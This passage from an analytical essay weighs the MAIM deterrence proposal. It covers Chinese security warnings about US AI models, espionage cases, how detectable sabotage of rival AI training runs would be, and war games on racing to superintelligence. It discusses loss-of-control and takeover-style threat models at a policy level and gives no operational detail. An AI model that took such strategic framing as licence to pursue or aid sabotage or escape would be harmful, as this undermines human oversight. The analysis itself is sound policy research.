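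*China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning* (Martin, 2026) summarises the six risks that Chen listed. The first is the use of AI to spread rumours and stir up opposition to the Communist Party. Chen also warned that AI was making it much cheaper to find security flaws and launch attacks on China's critical infrastructure. He named two American models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber, as signs of this change, but did not claim that anyone had used them against China. The other four risks are espionage and data leaks, American technology controls and alleged monopolies, the use of algorithms in governing society, and AI's effect on military operations.

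A Chinese security chief who names American models is clearly watching them, which gives the proposal some support. But the six risks do not include an American laboratory reaching superintelligence first and dominating China, though the one about military operations might cover part of that fear. Chen's remedies are Chinese technology, better regulation and stronger security at home. Rao (2026), in *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development*, notes that Beijing issued these warnings while dismissing American suggestions to slow development.

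Beijing also recognises loss of control, the other danger behind MAIM. The day after Chen's essay appeared, the Cyberspace Administration released a new version of its AI governance framework, which lists loss of control among the core risks. The framework is non-binding guidance for Chinese developers.

This fits Mazarr's observation earlier in 2026 that neither side "seems to be thinking this way". He writes that, according to most reports, Chinese experts consider spreading AI through the economy as important as building the most capable models. They also expect freely available Chinese models to win users around the world even if American ones are more powerful. People who see the contest this way do not expect to lose it suddenly.

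Official statements do not always reveal what governments plan. Green's research in American archives showed that officials who signed the ABM Treaty were privately looking for ways out of mutual vulnerability. Historians may one day find that Chinese or American planners in 2026 were thinking about superintelligence in ways their leaders did not mention.

### Would anyone know about sabotage?

In an April 2025 essay for MIRI, David Abecassis asked why, beyond export controls, the world was not already seeing threats or sabotage aimed at stopping AI progress. He left the question for later research. Governments may not yet think the danger is serious, or may be waiting until it is closer. They may also have begun such efforts in secret.

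A lack of public reports is weak evidence against secret sabotage. If an analyst thought there was a 50 per cent chance that the two governments were sabotaging each other's projects, and a 20 per cent chance that such an operation would become public, hearing nothing should lower the first estimate only to 44 per cent. If exposure were 90 per cent likely, the estimate should fall to 9 per cent. Stuxnet went unidentified for about a year, and sabotage of a training run would be even harder to detect because it could be mistaken for ordinary faults.

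Espionage is better documented. In 2024 American prosecutors charged a former Google engineer with stealing designs for AI chips and data centres while he was secretly working for Chinese companies. In 2026 the *New York Times* reported that American security services suspected a businesswoman close to Jensen Huang, then the head of Nvidia, of being a Chinese intelligence asset. China's foreign ministry called this a smear, and Nvidia said it had no reason to believe company secrets had been compromised. According to Bessent, Trump and Xi did not discuss the matter. The Google case looks like an attempt to catch up, and neither case shows that China was trying to find out how close an American project was to superintelligence, which is the kind of spying that MAIM depends on.

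The evidence that governments are preparing for sabotage is indirect. Martin describes leaked documents that appear to show a Chinese state-backed platform for rehearsing cyberattacks on the infrastructure of neighbouring countries. The Chinese state hackers who broke into American energy networks might be able to cut power to a data centre, but nothing public shows that they wanted access for that purpose. Beijing routinely denies carrying out such operations.

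### Do governments have the foresight?

Abecassis, Wildeford and Delaney doubt that governments would think far enough ahead to consider aggressive measures against a racing rival. Hendrycks and Khoja disagree. They argue that intelligence agencies need little reason to spy on foreign AI projects, and military hackers need little reason to prepare attacks on data centres, because both do such work even when the stakes are low. Many American security analysts already know the arguments about superintelligence, and Hendrycks and Khoja think it safe to assume that their Chinese counterparts are as alert. They expect norms to shift as the stakes become clear, until governments can justify disrupting a rival's project to their own citizens and to other countries.

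The proposal is probably right that states will be ready to attack a rival's data centres. But intelligence agencies prepare attacks on almost everything, so preparing one on a data centre reveals little about whether it would be carried out. Deterrence depends on whether a president or party leader would order the attack, and whether the rival believes it. For that, the leaders themselves would have to accept that an intelligence recursion could end in their country's subjugation. Chen's essay suggests that Chinese officials are alert to a more familiar threat, American hacking tools.

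Norms for nuclear weapons developed slowly. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949, and in 1958 Wohlstetter still had to explain to Western officials that owning bombs was not enough to deter an attack. If AI recursively improved itself to superintelligence in a year, governments would not have that much time to adjust, so they would have to change their minds before the process began.

This answer also makes the proposal hard to test. If a government sabotages a rival's project, MAIM seems confirmed, and if it does nothing, MAIM's supporters can say that the government has not yet understood the stakes. The forecast would still fail if a government publicly accepted that a rival was close to superintelligence, had the means to damage the project, and chose only to negotiate or speed up its own work. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, which gives an approximate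 date for such a test, although that system might fall short of a full recursion. China might also be an atypical case, since it is not far behind. Hendrycks and Khoja expect the most desperate reaction from states with weak AI programmes, such as Russia, which might prefer a preventive war if they lost hope of disrupting or copying their rivals' models.

### What players did in the games

No government has yet faced the situation the proposal describes, so researchers have turned to war games. The best documented is RAND's *Two Moonshots* exercise, and *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on six runs of it. Participants acted as advisers to the American president, and a facilitator played the national security adviser. In the first turn, they learned from intelligence reports that the Chinese Communist Party had decided to spend $200 billion to reach AGI within 12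 months. In the second, a leading American AI company announced that it had reached what it regarded as AGI and asked for direct government support.

Participants argued about whether to believe either claim. To address what was holding American companies back, they often recommended more investment and looser energy rules, and some wanted to give the laboratories access to sensitive or even classified data. They disagreed more about options that might help American AI but "undermine strategic and crisis stability". Those who thought the first country to reach AGI would gain a lasting advantage took such options more seriously. They also wanted a faster and more aggressive response, which would have meant bypassing the government's usual procedures. Participants who worried most about AI's danger to humanity were willing to give up some of the American lead to reach an understanding with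 China.

This supports one part of the proposal's reasoning, that people who expect a decisive advantage become readier to take risks. It gives less support to the claim that sabotage is the default, because many of the participants' ideas were about developing AI faster. The scenario's alarming budget figure also became outdated quickly. The imaginary Chinese programme cost about as much as Amazon alone planned to invest in 2026, so a government could no longer identify a bid for dominance from a budget of that size.

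*Intelligence Rising*, a tabletop game in which teams play governments and AI companies, has produced results closer to MAIM. In 43 games played over four years, its developers found that a race usually developed and that companies stressed safety to governments while often neglecting it internally. Governments that thought they were falling behind sometimes used military force to stop the leader from deploying a radically transformative system, and the developers have grown more concerned about this over time, according to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025).

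Abecassis saw a milder pattern in two other sets of exercises, *AI 2027* and *Superintelligence Rising*. The American and Chinese teams commonly sabotaged each other in secret, which slowed both, but he had not yet seen espionage, cyberattacks or even missile strikes halt AI development. Root's model of a single encounter between the two countries also ends in mutual sabotage, but this follows from assumed payoffs rather than people's choices.

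In these games, rivals attacked each other's projects, as Hendrycks and colleagues expect, but the prospect of attack did not deter them from racing. The results fit the more modest claim by Hendrycks and Khoja that sabotage could slow a determined racer and gain time. They also suggest that gaining time this way would require carrying out many attacks, each of which could go wrong.

### How much a game can prove

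Six runs are too few to show that an outcome is rare. If a deal with China, for example, had a 39 per cent chance of occurring in each run, it would still be absent from all six about 5 per cent of the time. Across 43 independent games, an outcome with only about a 7 per cent chance in each would be absent equally often, so an outcome's absence from all 43 would be much stronger evidence that it is rare. But games are seldom independent, because the same designers write the rules and the same facilitators run the sessions.

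If a designer decides that a successful cyberattack sets a team back by a tenth of its progress, sabotage won't stop a project no matter how many games are played. Abecassis's observation may therefore partly reflect what the designers believed about sabotage. The games also can't settle the argument about foresight, because the scenario tells players that a rival is close to AGI. A real president would have to work that out from uncertain intelligence, or might never consider the question. People who spend a day playing a game about superintelligence have usually thought about it more than most officials, and they don't lose a city or an election if they choose badly.

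Nuclear war games also gave conflicting results, and they could not show how likely a real war was. In 1961 Schelling ran a series of games on the Berlin crisis for American officials, and one of his colleagues was struck by how hard it was to start a fight. In Proud Prophet, a large Pentagon game in 1983, limited nuclear strikes led to all-out war.

Schelling valued games for a different reason, which was that they can raise possibilities a person would never think of alone. *Two Moonshots* was useful in this way. In both turns the president's advisers had to judge a technical claim, first about a Chinese timetable and then about an American company's own product, and they wanted the government to be able to check such claims quickly. Most of the literature on MAIM is about whether Washington could tell how close Beijing was to superintelligence. The players found that they were also unsure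 how close an American company was.
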